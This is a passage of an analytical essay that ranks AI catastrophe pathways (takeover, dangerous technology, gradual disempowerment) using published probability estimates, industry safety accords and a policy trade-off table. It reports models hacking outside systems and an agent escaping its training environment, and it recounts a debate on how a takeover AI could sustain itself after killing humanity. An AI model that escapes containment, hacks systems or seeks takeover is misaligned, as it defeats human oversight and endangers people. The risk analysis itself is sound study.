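If AGI arrives earlier, society has less time to collapse first, so the risk of that falls from 18% to 2%, but the risk of takeover rises only from 16% to 20%. Critch also expects AGI soon, and he still ranks slow loss of control as the largest risk.

Developing AI quickly could make takeover more likely by leaving less time for safety work. If arrival in year 2 raised the chance of takeover to 40%, takeover and collapse would each have a 39% chance of happening over the century. However, it would also leave less time to build Buterin's defences against pandemics. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains an automated researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model, so the technology could spread quickly too.

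The speed argument does support working on takeover now. People have to survive 2028 to deal with the dangers of 2060, and if they survive, they'll have some time to work on those later dangers.

### Could aligned AI rescue people from the other dangers?

An aligned AI far more capable than people could perhaps design vaccines, find attackers, and work out agreements that human diplomats never managed. If so, solving alignment would mostly remove the other two pathways.

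Critch expected about a 50% chance of extinction from interactions among AI systems some years after people had individually "safe" AGI systems. In a 2023 exchange with Critch, a reader suggested asking those systems to solve the bargaining problem, but worried that they might be bad at it, because bargaining is partly philosophical and developers may not train AI to be good at philosophy.

When the reader asked Critch for a success story, he had none. His best guess was a worldwide set of rules or norms for computing. Its thresholds would have to leave people free to think and use AI but unable to destroy civilisation, and enough people would have to find them fair. He also pointed to record-keeping and audits of computing power. All of this requires governments to agree first, but getting them to agree is the problem AI was supposed to solve.

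A more basic difficulty is whom the AI is aligned with. Another forum commenter expected companies to have both the motive and the tools to keep their own AI systems obedient. That would make a united AI revolt less likely, but it would leave companies and states with conflicting aims and better tools. In the example of the hundred firms, a perfectly loyal AI adviser would still tell each firm to hand over its decisions, so the firms would end up in the same trap.

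The advisers could also draft a contract that charged each firm 5 for handing over, and explain why everybody should sign. This would help if the main obstacle were that nobody had thought of it or understood the danger, but that doesn't seem to be the case in AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Dario Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, yet his company, Anthropic, has kept building. The commenter who gave 40% to slow loss of control doubted that Anthropic's own model would ever advise it to pause. But a company whose chief executive already wants everybody to slow down needs advice less than it needs some assurance that its rivals will slow down too.

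AI might help provide that assurance. Rivals could keep an agreement more easily if they could check what each other's AI systems were doing, and one forum commenter argued that creating trust between AI systems and aligning them are related problems. A tool that lets one AI inspect another's plans would also help human overseers. If so, agreements would be easiest to verify if people had solved alignment by learning to read an AI's goals, and AI would help much less if alignment had happened to work for reasons nobody understood. This is probably the best argument that aligned AI would remove the other pathways, though companies and armed forces would still have to let rivals inspect their systems.

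The figures in the table may already include whatever help aligned AI can give. Christiano expects 31% of futures without a takeover to go wrong anyway, and Critch expects 77%. In many of those futures, people have obedient AI that they can ask for help, so lowering either percentage to account for that help would probably count it twice. To bring Critch's 77% down to Christiano's 31%, aligned AI would have to prevent about 60% of the disasters that Critch still expects.

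An aligned superintelligence with no rivals could prevent more of the other catastrophes, but people might then depend on it completely. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". That future would still count as a success in Growiec and Prettner's model if the AI stayed aligned.

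Aligned AI would probably do more to protect against dangerous weapons than to curb the competition that drives gradual disempowerment. A vaccine or a software patch works without rivals having to give anything up, but an agreement to keep people in charge requires every party to forgo an advantage.

### Dangers that don't end

A small danger can overtake a large one if it lasts long enough. At a steady annual hazard of 1%, the chance of catastrophe within a century is

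1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

It would pass a one-off danger of 30% after 36 years. Deadlines hide this. Christiano's 9% covers only ten years, and if the same danger continued at the same rate, it would reach about 61% in a century, well above his 22% for takeover. (He may not expect it to continue, since he was worried about a period of unusually fast change.)

The arithmetic is right, but 1% a year is a very high hazard for a permanent catastrophe. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, biological risk experts gave a 1% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100, which is about 0.013% a year. At that rate, the cumulative risk would take some 1,700 years to reach 20%. Those forecasts came before recent advances in AI and leave out collapses with survivors, so the true figure could be much higher, but it would have to be nearly eighty times higher to reach 1% a year.

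The argument also requires the annual hazard to persist. If it started at 1% and fell by 5% of its value each year as defences improved, the total risk would never exceed about 18%. So the argument depends on whether defences catch up, and Bostrom disagrees about this with people who think the world is safer than he fears.

Takeover may also be a recurring danger, because each generation of AI could design the next, and alignment could fail at any step. Christiano puts the probability of such later takeovers at 7%. A longer period therefore adds most to the risk from whichever danger people can't permanently end, which might be misalignment.

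### If only extinction counts

Christiano's ranking changes if doom means only human extinction. If a quarter of AI takeovers cause extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, Christiano's 22 percentage points for takeover fall to 5.5. If one in three of the other mass-death disasters kills everyone, the 9 points for those disasters fall to 3. The 15 points for other failures, such as permanent dystopia, fall to almost nothing. Takeover stays first, but dangerous technology moves from third place to second.

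The commenter's ranking is harder to overturn. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, the 10% for takeover contributes 2.5 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Slow loss of influence, at 40%, would still contribute more if over one in sixteen of those worlds ended in extinction. Critch's ranking doesn't change, because he thinks people without power will die.

Better training might lower the risk of extinction without lowering P(doom) much. A reader of the review argued that today's friendly chatbots could pass on a little of their concern for people to later systems, which might then spare humanity without giving it a meaningful share of the universe's resources. The reader regards this outcome as permanent disempowerment. The reviewer would count it as a success for ordinary training only if people also kept some control.

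### How one pathway feeds another

Each pathway can make the others more likely, which a ranking by size leaves out. Racing is the clearest case. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report doesn't prove that competition was the reason. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its restricted training environment, and that the company complained of "a real competitive cost". The table would count a coordination failure of this kind under misaligned AI.

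Dependence on machines also makes takeover easier. In an online discussion about whether AI could defeat humanity, a sceptic pointed out that an AI that killed everyone would still need electricity, spare parts and new robots. The sceptic thought this would require at least the economy of a small city, and perhaps a million humanoid robots to run it. Another participant thought the AI could live on scrap metal and existing chips for thirty years while it rebuilt. Either way, a society that has already automated its mines and power stations has built much of what the AI would need. The sceptic also argued that an AI couldn't safely wait for that much automation, because people would build rival systems in the meantime.

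Suppose half of all worlds come to depend heavily on machines. AI takes over in 30% of those worlds, and people slowly lose all influence in another 20%. In the other half, AI takes over in 10% of worlds and nothing else goes wrong. Overall, takeover accounts for 20 percentage points of the risk and gradual disempowerment for 10. But if people avoided dependence, the total risk would fall from 30% to 10%, a drop twice as large as gradual disempowerment's share.

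Fear of weapons can push people towards concentrated power. A government that expects an engineered plague has a reason to watch everyone, and a country that expects its rival to build superintelligence has a reason to build it first. Participants in the discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper disagreed about how bad it would be for a country to win that race. One thought a victory for the United States was less likely to concentrate power than one for China, because the United States is a democracy with a tradition of individual rights. Another answered that any country with a decisive advantage will act on its needs, regardless of its history. The first view seems right as a comparison of the two countries today, but it depends on American democracy surviving after the government no longer needs its citizens' work, which the paper questions.

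### What companies have agreed so far

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Basu describes a one-page, voluntary pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The pact also mentions possible future laws. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

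The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for completing the audits. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the systems being audited could design their successors before a year-long audit ends.

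OpenAI went further in November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty for breaking the rules.

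The proposal at least accounts for the risk that cautious companies fall behind, which is why OpenAI wants shared rules. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written in September that OpenAI would hold back on its own if necessary but couldn't solve the problem alone, as paraphrased by Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*. He thought enforcing safety standards would take international coordination. No Chinese company signed the accord, and any of the six signatories could leave it.

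These steps are better evidence that companies see the danger than that they can prevent it. They also focus on misaligned AI. A limit on how far AI may exceed human ability does little about systems that only match it. Those systems can replace managers and officials, and expert-level ones may be able to help someone make a pathogen. Audits could catch dangerous biological advice, but an auditor who found a company's models safe and obedient would have no reason to object if they replaced all its employees.

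### Policies that help with one danger and worsen another

The likely direction of each policy's effect is easier to judge than its size:

| Policy | Takeover | Dangerous technology | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified international pause on more capable AI | Lower | Lower | Lower while it lasts |
| Human decision-makers required in key industries | Lower | Little change | Lower |
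| Cleaner indoor air and more secure software | Slightly lower | Lower | Little change |
| More obedient AI and no other change | Lower | Possibly higher | Possibly higher |
| Constant surveillance | Slightly lower | Lower | Possibly higher |
| Powerful models that anyone can download | Possibly higher | Higher | Possibly lower |

A pause in AI development comes closest to reducing all three risks. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, and governments then to reach an international agreement. This would give researchers more time to work on alignment, cities time to improve their defences, and voters time to decide which jobs they want people to keep. But firms could still automate with the AI they already have, and new medicines would be delayed. If one country secretly kept developing AI, the least trustworthy developer could also end up in the lead.

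Whoever enforces a pause also gains power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But competition also puts a company at a disadvantage if it stops to fix a problem. Shared limits are meant to slow all the competitors while keeping several of them, which is sensible if somebody can check that they comply. Without checks, the limits would mostly restrain the companies that already wanted to be careful.

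When a policy reduces one risk but raises another, its value depends on how someone splits P(doom). Suppose better methods for making AI obedient halve the risk of takeover but raise every other risk by a fifth, because more people trust AI with more decisions. On Christiano's figures, takeover risk falls from 22% to 11% and the rest rises from 24% to about 29%, so the total falls from 46% to 40%. On the commenter's figures, takeover risk falls from 10% to 5% and the rest rises from 40% to 48%, so the total rises from 50% to 53% if the two don't overlap.
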